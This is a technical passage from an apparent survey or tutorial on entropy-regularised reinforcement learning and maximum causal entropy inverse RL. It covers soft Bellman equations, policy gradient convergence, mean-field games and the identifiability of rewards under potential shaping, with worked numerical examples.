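The soft Bellman equations also arise from a question about probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which is "yes" with probability exp(r(s,a)). (Rewards must not be positive for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them ensures that.) We then ask how the agent probably acted, given that every answer was "yes". By Bayes' theorem,

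P(ζ | every answer is yes) ∝ p₀(s₀) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(r(sₜ,aₜ))

if the agent would otherwise pick its actions uniformly at random. Let exp(V(s)) be the probability that all remaining answers are "yes" from state s, leaving out the constant factors from the uniform choices. When transitions are deterministic, V satisfies the soft Bellman equation with α = 1.

When transitions are random, the calculation gives

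Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

instead of an average of V. This is the optimism of the 2008 approximation again, and inference explains where it comes from. Consider the safe path with a return of 1 and the shortcut that returns 1 or −100 with equal chance. After we subtract 1 from every return, the safe path always gets a "yes" and the shortcut gets one half of the time. An agent choosing by a coin toss gets a "yes" on three quarters of its trips, and a third of those trips used the shortcut. That is a correct answer to the question of what happened on the successful trips. It is a bad policy for the next trip, because knowing that a trip succeeded tells us something about its luck as well as about the agent's choice.

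Levine corrects this by fixing the starting and transition probabilities at their true values and finding the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to the conditional distribution in KL divergence. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the best member of a simpler family. Minimising the divergence maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, so the solution again satisfies the ordinary soft Bellman equations. In the example, the best policy almost always takes the safe path. Its divergence from the conditional distribution is 0.41 nats, which no policy can reduce because none controls the shortcut's outcome.

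### Choosing the next state directly

There are problems in which the optimistic formula is correct. In Todorov's linearly solvable decision processes, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes them, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. It pays a cost q(s) for being in a state, plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the "passive dynamics" p(s′|s), which describe what happens if it does nothing. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from s. Under the substitution z(s) = exp(−v(s)), the Bellman equation becomes linear:

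z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The optimal probability of moving to s′ is proportional to p(s′|s)z(s′). *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) uses this method for tasks with logical goals, where z is the leading eigenvector of a matrix. When the process never ends, the equation also has a constant factor that depends on the average cost per step. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) shows that, under suitable conditions on the passive dynamics, z is then unique up to a positive multiple, so v is unique up to an added constant.

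In a deterministic environment, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, and the passive dynamics are the reference policy. The linear equation is then the 2008 backward pass with a reference policy added.

The two problems differ when the dynamics are random. The 2008 approximation treats the agent as able to guarantee that the shortcut succeeds by accepting a penalty of log 2. That is reasonable if the agent is a robot that can push against a disturbance and the KL divergence is a fair measure of the effort, but a person slipping on ice can't control the slide, however much effort they make.

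### Moving the reference policy

A fixed temperature leaves a permanent bias. Mirror descent avoids it by using the current policy πₖ as the reference for the next one:

ρₖ₊₁ maximises Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) · [r(s,a) − α log(π(a|s)/πₖ(a|s))] subject to the flow constraints

As in relative entropy policy search, the penalty has no lasting effect. Step k multiplies the policy by exp((r + γPVₖ − Vₖ)/α), where PVₖ is the average of Vₖ over the next state. After K steps, the exponents add up to (K/α)(r + γPV̄ − V̄), where V̄ is the average of the K value functions. The resulting policy solves a single soft planning problem with the starting policy as reference and temperature α/K, so the penalty's influence shrinks as 1/K. If the agent starts from the uniform policy at our settings, the bound on lost return is 1.39 after one step and 0.14 after ten.

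Dual averaging uses plain entropy as its regulariser in every round but lowers the temperature from one round to the next. If the temperature in round K is α/K, dual averaging produces the same policies as mirror descent started from the uniform policy.

Neu and colleagues used these methods to interpret algorithms that other researchers had derived separately. An exact mirror-descent step requires solving a complete soft planning problem, and two well-known algorithms take cheaper steps. Dynamic policy programming applies the soft Bellman operator only once per step, with the current policy as the reference. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) computes the ordinary value of the current policy, without entropy, and then sets

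πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(Aₖ(s,a)/α)

where Aₖ is the ordinary advantage. The designers of TRPO had claimed only that each policy is at least as good as the last one, which leaves open the possibility of getting stuck. Neu and colleagues showed that the exact version is identical to an algorithm from 2009 with a known guarantee, so it converges to the optimal policy.

Geist and colleagues analysed a broader family of such methods. They proved that if every computation is exact, the average loss over K iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Planning with a fixed regulariser converges much faster, with an error proportional to γᴷ, but to a biased solution. Their bound for mirror descent averages the errors over all iterations, whereas in ordinary approximate planning the most recent errors matter most.

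### Entropy with the state distribution held fixed

A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2016, also adds an entropy bonus. But as Neu and colleagues point out, it weights the entropy in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, and it ignores how a new policy would change those visits. Its updates approximate

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp(Aₖ(s,a)/α)

where Aₖ again leaves out future entropy. This is a different objective from reward plus causal entropy. With no rewards, every advantage is zero and the update gives a uniform policy. In the example with the four-action state M, the agent then takes x half the time, instead of the 80% of the time that maximises causal entropy. In the two-state example with θ = 1 and α = 1, the agent takes b 47% of the time instead of 52%.

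Neu and colleagues object that this objective isn't convex in the policy or in ρ, so the algorithm may stop at a bad local optimum. This is true of expected return plus the fixed-weight entropy, but if we also hold the state distribution fixed in the return term, the objective is concave in the policy and the update above maximises it exactly. Their more serious objection is that the weights change with the policy, so each iteration optimises a different objective and the process may never converge. They recommend optimising reward plus the true causal entropy, whose gradient is just as easy to estimate.

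The researchers compared several algorithms on a grid where each move succeeded 90% of the time. Walls gave a small penalty, and three goals gave rewards of 5, 50 and 200. The goal with the largest reward was the hardest to reach. Each algorithm had to learn the transition probabilities as it went, over 500 iterations of 500 samples each. The researchers repeated every setting 20 times.

No algorithm reached even the middle goal when the entropy term was very strong, and all of them settled on that goal too early when it was very weak. At intermediate strengths, most of them sometimes found the best path, but soft value iteration with a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference never did. Neu and colleagues conclude that fixing both is a bad choice. The A3C objective performed about as well as the one they recommend, and both did slightly better than the mirror-descent methods. The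 theoretical problem did no visible harm in this experiment, but a single small grid can't rule out harm elsewhere.

The experiment tests exploration as well as planning, and an entropy bonus is a crude way to explore. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, note that the randomness it produces doesn't depend on what the agent has yet to learn. An agent gets the same bonus for choosing evenly between two paths whether it knows both well or has tried one a thousand times and the other never. To address this, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) modifies the inference framework to include uncertainty about the environment, using a method called K-learning.

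### How fast policy gradients converge

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by gradient ascent on its parameters. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has one parameter, and a softmax (exponentiating and dividing by the total) turns the parameters for each state into action probabilities. Ying and Zhu show that the resulting optimisation problem is the one over visitation measures with d(s)π(a|s) substituted for ρ(s,a). This change of variables keeps the optimum but loses the concavity, so fast convergence is no longer automatic.

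Mei and colleagues show how a poor starting policy can slow learning, using a single state and three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Without an entropy bonus, an agent that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the agent first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The gradient for an action is proportional to the action's probability, so an agent that rarely takes the best action learns about it slowly.

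They proved that the error without entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps and no faster. For large t and step sizes up to 1, it is at least (1−γ)⁵Δ²/(12t), where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other action in the same state. With the entropy bonus, the error in reward plus entropy is at most

(1/p) · (1 + α log|A|)/(1−γ)² · e^(−C(t−1))

where p is the smallest starting probability of any state. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. The theorem assumes exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, a positive starting probability for every state, and a step size of (1−γ)³/(8 + α(4 + 8 log|A|)), which is about 0.0001 at our settings.

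The entropy bonus keeps the probability of every action above some positive level throughout the search, so no action disappears from the gradient. It also makes the gradient larger near the optimum. The gradient's guaranteed size is proportional to the square root of the remaining error instead of the error itself, which means 0.01 instead of 0.0001 when the error is 0.0001.

The constant C can be extremely small, though. Cen and colleagues restate the bound with its constants, which include (1−γ)⁴, the number of states and the square of the smallest action probability during the search. For 100 equally likely starting states and our other settings, even with the most favourable values for the remaining terms, the bound guarantees only that the error falls by a factor of e every 150 billion steps. Actual runs may be much faster. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement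 Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that, without regularisation, the method can take exponential time or worse just to reduce the error to a constant level.

Natural policy gradients have much better constants. They rescale the gradient to account for how much each parameter changes the policy. With the entropy bonus, the update is

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s)^(1 − ηα/(1−γ)) · exp(ηQₜ(s,a)/(1−γ))

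where η is the step size and Qₜ includes future entropy. Cen and colleagues proved that if η is at most (1−γ)/α and the values are exact, the largest error in Q after t+1 steps is at most

C₁ γ (1 − ηα)ᵗ

C₁ is the initial error in Q plus 2α(1 − ηα/(1−γ)) times the largest initial error in the logarithm of the policy. The rate doesn't depend on the number of states. At the largest permitted step size, the old policy drops out of the update and the method becomes soft policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy and then sets the new one proportional to exp(Q/α). The error then shrinks by a factor of γ per step at any temperature.

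These rates are for convergence to the best policy with the bonus. To get within ε of the best return without the bonus, Cen and colleagues set α to (1−γ)ε/(4 log|A|). At our settings, ε = 0.1 gives α = 0.0018, and about 60 rounds of soft policy iteration are enough. If the estimates of Q have errors, the gap to the optimum shrinks equally fast until it reaches a floor proportional to the size of those errors.

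Researchers have since extended the results beyond the tabular case. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves linear convergence, up to the approximation error, when a weighted sum of features determines the policy and the features meet extra conditions. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) obtained a linear rate for ordinary policy gradients with continuous states and actions. They analysed gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and assumed that the features can represent each policy's soft Q function exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the state.

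### Robustness to changed rewards

An entropy bonus also protects the agent against certain errors in the reward. For the version with a uniform reference policy, the exact statement in each state is

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − α KL(π‖uniform) = min over Δ of Σₐ π(a)(Q(a) + Δ(a))

where the minimum is over all changes Δ for which the average of exp(−Δ(a)/α) over the actions is at most 1. The agent behaves as if an opponent saw its policy and then changed the reward within these limits. The worst change is Δ(a) = −α log(|A|π(a)), which lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than average and raises the others.

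When α = 1 and the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the opponent lowers the first action's reward by 0.47 and raises the second's by 0.92. The agent's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19, which is the KL divergence of its policy from uniform. An agent that always takes the first action loses 0.69. At the best soft policy, the opponent's worst change to the rewards makes all actions in a state equally good, so the agent cannot gain by switching.

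*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) and its longer version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), use the Legendre–Fenchel transform to develop the equivalence between robust and regularised planning. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the set of changed rewards that corresponds to any convex regulariser. Every policy's value under the worst reward in that set equals its value under the regularised objective.

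With four actions and α = 0.1, the opponent can lower an action's reward by at most 0.14 per step, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger mistakes in the reward. It also doesn't cover mistakes about the transitions, because their harm depends on V and a fixed penalty on the action probabilities can't represent that. For example, moving 1% of the probability from a state worth 10 to a state worth 0 lowers the expected value by 0.1 before discounting, while moving it between two equally good states has no effect.

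### Planning without seeing the full state

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. When the agent observes only part of the state, the variational form of the problem still makes sense, and Levine notes that we can restrict the policy to depend only on what the agent observes. But the soft Bellman equations no longer give the best such policy directly, because they treat each state separately, while the agent has to use the same action probabilities in all the states it can't tell apart.

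In practice, agents often summarise their past observations, for example in the memory of a neural network, and treat the summary as if it were the state. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) studies Q-learning, which estimates Q from experience, when the agent uses such a summary and a regularised policy. Under mild conditions, the estimates converge to the solution of a regularised decision process over the summaries. That process depends on the policy the agent followed while collecting experience. If two hidden situations lead to the same summary, Q averages over them according to how often the agent met each one, so exploring differently can change the final policy. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one for the original problem.

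## When the inverse problem has a unique, computable solution

Causal entropy is strictly concave in the visitation measure ρ, so MCE IRL has at most one optimal measure. It has none if no policy matches the demonstrator's features. Even when an optimal ρ exists, there may be no finite weights θ that produce it, or there may be infinitely many.

### Attainable features

In the two-state example, the expected feature value lies between 0 and 1 under every policy, and θ has a finite solution only when the target μ̂ is strictly between those limits. Suppose the only recorded trajectory takes b, happens to reach s₁ and then takes c, so that μ̂ = 2. The search minimises the dual function g(θ) = E[V₀(s₀)] − θ·μ̂. For large θ, V₀(s₀) is close to θ + log 2, so the dual is close to log 2 − θ. This decreases without bound as θ grows, so the search keeps raising θ. A target of exactly 1 also sends θ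 to infinity, as explained earlier, although a matching policy exists.

With several features, the attainable feature expectations form a polytope. Finite weights exist exactly when the target is in the polytope's relative interior, meaning not on an outer face. This is equivalent to Slater's condition from the section on visitation measures, that some matching ρ is positive at every reachable state-action pair. Ziebart and colleagues used this condition in 2010 to show that the best policy has the form exp(Q − V).

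An exactly optimal demonstrator usually fails the condition. If the demonstrator's policy has the highest possible return for some weights, any policy that matches its expected features has the same return and so never takes a strictly worse action. But an MCE policy with finite weights gives every action a positive probability. MCE IRL therefore has a finite solution only if the demonstrator is suboptimal under every weighting of the features that makes some policies better than others.

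### Matching within a tolerance

The usual cure is to require only that each feature expectation comes within ε of its target. Each feature then has an upper and a lower limit, with a separate non-negative multiplier for each, and θᵢ is the difference between the two multipliers. Only one of the limits can bind at a time, so the dual becomes

minimise E[V₀(s₀)] − θ·μ̂ + ε Σᵢ |θᵢ|

Dudík and Schapire derived this absolute-value penalty for ordinary maximum-entropy models, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the analysis extends to causal entropy.

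The earlier sample of 100 trajectories had an average feature of 1.05. With a tolerance of 0.04, the target is still unreachable, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires an infinite θ. A tolerance of 0.09 lowers the required average to 0.96, which gives θ = 1.23. For the single lucky trajectory, the tolerance has to exceed 1, but at a tolerance of 1.3 even the θ = 0 policy satisfies the constraint, so the fitted weight is zero.

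Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, suggests how large the tolerance should be. Suppose k features have values between −R and R, and multiply the feature expectations by 1−γ. With N independent trajectories, all the sample averages are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (2R²/ε²) · log(2k/δ)

For 20 features with R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 1,337 trajectories. The demonstrator's policy then satisfies the relaxed constraints. Policies that give every action a positive probability can be arbitrarily close to it, so Slater's condition also holds. The fitted policy's features are within 2ε of the demonstrator's true ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound requires 16 times as many trajectories for the same settings, but it also controls the entropy term and the error in the policy.

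Alternatively, we can add a squared penalty, (c/2)‖θ‖², which gives a unique finite θ for any target. With c = 1, the lucky trajectory gives a θ of about 1.06, which depends at least as much on the choice of c as on the evidence.

### One policy, many weights

Suppose some weighted combination of features has the same expected total under every policy. Adding any multiple of it to the reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. A road model that includes total miles, motorway miles and other miles has such a combination, because the first is the sum of the other two. So does any discounted problem with a feature that equals 1 at every step, since that feature's total is always 1/(1−γ).

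Other cases come from the flow constraints. In the two-state example, the expected number of visits to s₁ is half the expected number of uses of b under every policy. If we include both counts as features, we can raise the weight on s₁ by any amount and lower the weight on b by half as much without changing any policy's expected reward.

θ has no other sources of ambiguity. If two weight vectors produce the same policy, subtracting one set of soft Bellman equations from the other shows that their rewards differ by a form of potential shaping, whose total is the same for every feasible ρ. So θ, when it exists, is unique if no nontrivial combination of features has the same total for every feasible ρ. The policy is unique either way.

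### Finite and infinite horizons

With a fixed number of steps T, the conditions above are enough. The backward pass ends after T steps, all totals are finite, and the policy may depend on the step.

With an infinite horizon, the entropy of whole trajectories is generally infinite. For example, an agent that chooses actions by tossing a fair coin adds log 2 at every step. Discounted causal entropy stays finite because it is at most log|A|/(1−γ). Bloem and Bambos studied this version in 2014 and, with Zhou, extended the work in 2018. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* explains that the 2018 version uses normalised visitation measures to make the problem convex.

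The policy no longer needs to depend on the step. Dividing the ρ of a step-dependent policy by its state marginal gives a stationary policy with the same ρ and so the same feature expectations. The stationary policy also has at least as much causal entropy, because it replaces the action probabilities at different steps with their average, and averaging never lowers entropy. For example, an agent that alternates between left and right in a single state, starting with left, has zero causal entropy. With γ = 0.9, left gets 52.6% of the discounted visits, so a stationary agent that goes left with that probability has the same ρ and a causal entropy of 6.92 nats.

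*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* also states that maximum likelihood is infeasible with an infinite horizon, because a whole path has no usable probability. But the discounted log-probabilities of the individual choices have a finite sum, which the same researchers later maximised in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*. The later paper rules out maximum likelihood for finite horizons with separate weights at each step. This also seems too pessimistic, because the V terms cancel from one step to the next, as in the original derivation, so the discounted log-likelihood is again minus the dual.

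### Long-run averages

Without discounting, we can use the average reward per step. This average is well defined for any starting state only if the starting state eventually stops affecting which states the agent visits. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* therefore assumes that, under every policy, the distribution over states settles to a single long-run distribution instead of cycling.

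This is a strong assumption, and the paper's malware example violates it. A machine has one of ten infection levels, from 0 to 0.9. Repairing it returns it to 0, and neglecting it moves it to a random level at least as bad as the current one. If a policy repairs machines at 0 and neglects those at 0.9, machines at either level stay there, so the long-run average infection is 0 or 0.9 depending on the start. The violation does no harm in the experiment, which fixes the long-run distribution at the observed one.

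The values are unique only up to a constant, and the soft Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, because adding 1 to every V adds 1 to every result. The paper restores the contraction by assuming that every action in every state leads to state y with probability at least ξ(y), where the ξ(y) have a positive sum. If we subtract ξ from the transition probabilities, every Q falls by the same amount, Σ_y ξ(y)V(y), so the policy doesn't change. The remaining probabilities add up to κ = 1 − Σ_y ξ(y), which acts like a discount factor. In the paper's second example, each transition has a 20% chance of being uniformly random, so κ = 0.8 and each application of the modified operator shrinks the error by at least 20%.

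### Very large populations

A mean-field game has infinitely many agents, and each agent's rewards and transitions depend on d, the distribution of the population over states. Drivers in a city are an approximate example. A stationary equilibrium is a policy and a distribution d such that the policy is optimal given d, and d stays the same when everyone follows the policy.

This dependence on d makes the problem non-convex in ρ. The transition probabilities change with d, which is a sum of entries of ρ, so the flow constraints contain products of unknowns. The mean-field papers avoid this by fixing the population at the demonstrators' distribution, d_demo. The transition probabilities are then constants, and requiring the policy to reproduce d_demo adds only linear constraints. If d were free, the solution might match the demonstrators' features at a different distribution, where the policy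 need not be an equilibrium.

If the demonstrators were in equilibrium and their true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then with d fixed, the fitted policy and d_demo form an equilibrium for that reward. This holds because the fitted policy has the same return as the demonstrators' policy, which was the best response to d_demo. Unlike in many other approaches, the equilibrium is exact and its reward has no entropy bonus.

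For linear rewards, the algorithm treats the multipliers of the flow and population constraints as variables alongside the reward weights. The dual is then the logarithm of a single sum over state-action pairs, minus linear terms. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can minimise it without using the soft Bellman equations.

In both linear versions, the error provably shrinks by a constant factor per step if certain vectors, one for each state-action pair, span the space of multipliers. This condition can never hold in the discounted version. Each vector contains a set of transition probabilities and an indicator of the current state, both of which sum to 1, so raising all the multipliers of one kind and lowering all those of the other by the same amount has no effect. The average-reward version removes this redundancy, but its condition is still hard to meet. With |S| states and two actions,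 there are at most 2|S| − 1 independent differences between the vectors, and the condition requires 2|S| − 2 plus the number of features, so it can hold only if there is a single feature.

The theorem also requires a finite minimum, which generally does not exist when the demonstrators are exactly optimal. The equilibrium result and the convergence rate therefore rest on conflicting assumptions, except when the demonstrators are indifferent between all their actions.

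### The mean-field experiments

In the malware experiment, the demonstrators repair a machine if its infection level is 0.5 or higher. After 80,000 steps, the fitted policy repairs machines at levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with probabilities of 0.11, 0.86 and 0.98. The largest error is 0.136, partly because no finite multipliers can produce a deterministic policy.

We can learn little about reward learning from this experiment, because d_demo alone determines the policy. At each level from 0.2 upwards, the share of machines minus the share one level below equals the share of machines that are at that level and neglected, divided by the number of levels from there to the top. At 0.5 the difference is zero, so the demonstrators neglect none of the machines there. At 0.4 it is 0.0121, and multiplying by six gives the entire share at that level, 0.0728, so they neglect all the machines there. The same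 calculation gives the policy at the other levels. Since only one policy is feasible, every feature is constant over the feasible set, and the data don't determine any of the three reward weights.

Two of the weights could not be identified separately even if other policies were feasible. One multiplies a machine's own infection, and the other multiplies that infection times the population average, which is fixed at 0.317. The true weights are −0.1 and −1, but −0.417 and 0 would give the same rewards at this average. The two pairs would predict different behaviour if the average changed.

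The second average-reward experiment uses a kernel reward. Customers stay with their current service provider or switch to the other one, and the demonstrators' policy is again deterministic. After 80,000 steps, the largest error in the policy is 0.065. For this algorithm, the paper proves that the smallest gradient over K steps of size η satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≤ 2(L* − L₀)/(ηK)

where L₀ is the starting log-likelihood and L* its upper limit. In the experiment, L* − L₀ is log 2, so the theorem guarantees a gradient of length 0.139 or less. The actual length at the end was 0.016.

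*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* compares kernel and linear rewards in a traffic problem with four levels of congestion and two routes. Drivers take the main road 85% of the time in light traffic and 20% of the time in heavy traffic. The kernel method recovers their policy with an error of 0.10%, compared with 11.60% for a linear reward with separate weights for states, actions and the population.

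| Congestion | Demonstrators, main road | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light to medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

A linear reward can't favour one road in light traffic and the other in heavy traffic, and the paper attributes the gap to this limitation. With the paper's transition probabilities, however, a linear reward can still reproduce the demonstrators exactly, because a driver's choice also depends on where each road leads. This reward adds 1.44 for taking the main road and, relative to light traffic, subtracts about 4.0, 7.0 and 9.3 for the three heavier levels. Drivers in heavy traffic then choose the alternative route because it is more likely to get them out of congestion. The linear method had probably not converged after 10,000 steps. The kernel method had one coefficient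 for each of the eight state-action pairs, so it could represent any reward at this population.

### Several agents at once

Fixing the population works because no single agent can change it. With only a few agents, each one's choices affect the others. Ziebart and colleagues found in 2010 that maximising the joint causal entropy of several agents produces constraints containing products of the agents' policies. The problem is then non-convex unless all agents share one reward.

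The visitation measure doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose two people decide independently each day whether to visit a café, and all we know is that they meet there on 4% of days. If each visits on 20% of days, the entropy is 1.001 nats. The maximum is 1.004 nats, reached when one person visits on about 31% of days and the other on about 13%. Swapping the two people gives the same entropy, so the best policies aren't unique. If we average the two solutions, each person visits on 22% of days and they meet on 4.9%, which no longer matches the observed 4%.

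We could make the constraint linear by using one distribution over pairs of choices. Its entropy is highest when the two people meet on 4% of days and each of the other three outcomes has a probability of 32%. Each person then visits on 36% of days. If they chose independently, they would meet on 13% of days, so the solution assumes that they coordinate to avoid each other.

Ziebart and colleagues repeatedly fit one agent at a time while holding the others fixed. The recorded feature totals may be unattainable given the current estimates of the other agents, so the researchers instead match the totals that the agent's recorded actions would produce alongside those estimates. They accept that the result may not be optimal.

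A good match also guarantees less with several agents. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, studied imitation of players in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. If the players visit every state, an exact match of ρ recovers the equilibrium. If they leave some states unvisited, the match does not constrain behaviour there, and one player may be able to gain by steering the game into those states. The gain can be proportional to 1/(1−γ), the same scale as the returns themselves.

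Matching only the state marginal can fail even when the players visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues constructed a cooperative game in which both the demonstrators and the imitators spend a third of their time in each of three states. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrators' return is 6.7 and the imitators' is −10.

### Computing time and data

An exact update of θ takes two passes. With 1,000 states, four actions and 50 steps, each pass needs about 200 million multiplications if any state can follow any other, but no more than about one million if each action has at most five possible next states.

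With an infinite horizon, the backward pass continues until the values converge. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes 132 applications of the soft Bellman operator at γ = 0.9 and 1,375 at γ = 0.99. The discounted visits solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, so we can compute them without simulating any steps.

The number of updates depends on the shape of the dual. For the finite-horizon problem, *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* proves that after K updates of size η,

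g(θ_K) − g(θ*) ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2ηK)

if η is small enough. This result needs no spanning condition, but it is useful only if a finite θ* exists. The bound from the customer experiment means that bringing the gradient within ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Zeng and colleagues improve the policy by only one step per update, which makes each update cheaper, but their bound on the squared length of the gradient shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. The 1/ε² steps mentioned earlier for their method bring that squared length within ε. Bringing the length itself within ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴.

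These bounds on computing time assume that the demonstrators' statistics are exact. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* calls the analysis of estimation errors straightforward, but the malware example suggests otherwise. Under the flow constraints, the share of machines cannot decrease as the infection level rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The true shares are equal at the six levels from 0.4 to 0.9, so almost any sample would show a decrease between some of them, and no policy could reproduce the estimated population. The population constraints therefore need a tolerance too. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* calls finite-sample bounds a crucial next step.

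## What demonstrations reveal about the reward

MCE IRL has at most one best policy, and with suitable features, the feature weights are unique too. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine it uniquely.

### Solving for the reward

Suppose we know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's exact policy, which gives every action a positive probability. At temperature 1, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q is the reward plus γ times the average V of the next state. Rearranging gives

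r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

We observe π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, there is exactly one reward that has π as its best policy and V as its value function. To check this, put the reward back into the soft Bellman equation. Q(s,a) becomes log π(a|s) + V(s), and so

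log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)) = V(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s)

The chosen V therefore solves the equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

The reward has |S|·|A| values, one for each state-action pair. The policy has only |S|·(|A|−1) independent values, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so it leaves |S| degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the reward has 400 values, and even unlimited demonstrations leave 100 degrees of freedom undetermined.

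Setting V to zero gives r = log π, a reward that needs no inference. In the 2008 method's backward pass, V is instead log Z, which differs from state to state. Cao and colleagues' suggestion that the method tacitly assumes a constant V, and so treats the demonstrator as short-sighted, is therefore not true in general.

### Potential shaping

Take two rewards that fit the same policy, one with value function V and the other with V − Φ. By the formula above, the second reward equals the first plus

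γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999 as a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy alone. Gleave and Toyer prove directly that it leaves the soft policy alone too. Let Q′ be the soft Q function for the shaped reward. Moving Φ(s) to the left side of its Bellman equation gives

Q′(s,a) + Φ(s) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′) + log Σ exp(Q′(s′,a′))]

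= r(s,a) + γ E[log Σ exp(Q′(s′,a′) + Φ(s′))]

where the sums run over the next action a′. So Q′ + Φ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the original reward, and it must equal Q. Shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s), and the policy depends only on their difference.

The shaping terms have no effect because all but one cancel when added up along a trajectory. Each γᵗΦ(sₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first, which appears only with a minus sign, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

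If the reward also depends on the next state, we can raise it for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that these two changes are the only ones that never affect the maximum-causal-entropy policy. They also leave the ranking of all policies by expected return unchanged. So if the model of the demonstrator is right, MCE IRL recovers how the demonstrator's reward ranks every policy in that environment, including policies the demonstrator would never follow. An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals much less, since even a reward of zero everywhere would explain the behaviour.

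*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward is also unconstrained wherever the demonstrator goes with probability zero.

### When the environment changes

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, left or right, and presses a button at each step. The green button leaves it where it is, and the red button moves it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is zero everywhere, so the demonstrator has no preference between the rooms or the buttons and presses at random. We then shape this reward with the potential Φ(left) = 0 and Φ(right) = 1.

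| Room and button | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, green | 0 | 0 |
| Left, red | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right, green | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right, red | 0 | −1 |

With either reward, the soft policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both rooms. In the left room, red earns 0.9 immediately but leads to a room worth 1 less, and after discounting, this loss exactly cancels the gain.

Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that green moves the agent and red leaves it in place. With the true reward, the agent still presses each button half the time. With the shaped reward, it can now collect 0.9 in the left room without leaving. Solving the soft Bellman equations again shows that it presses red in the left room 86% of the time and green in the right room 86% of the time. Both choices put it in the left room for the next step, so it now spends 86% of its time there instead of half.

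The 0.9 could belong to pressing red or to arriving in the right room. The two always happen together in the original environment, so no amount of data from it can show which is correct. If the 0.9 belonged to the arrival, it would move to the green button when the wires were swapped, and the agent would still choose between the buttons with equal probability.

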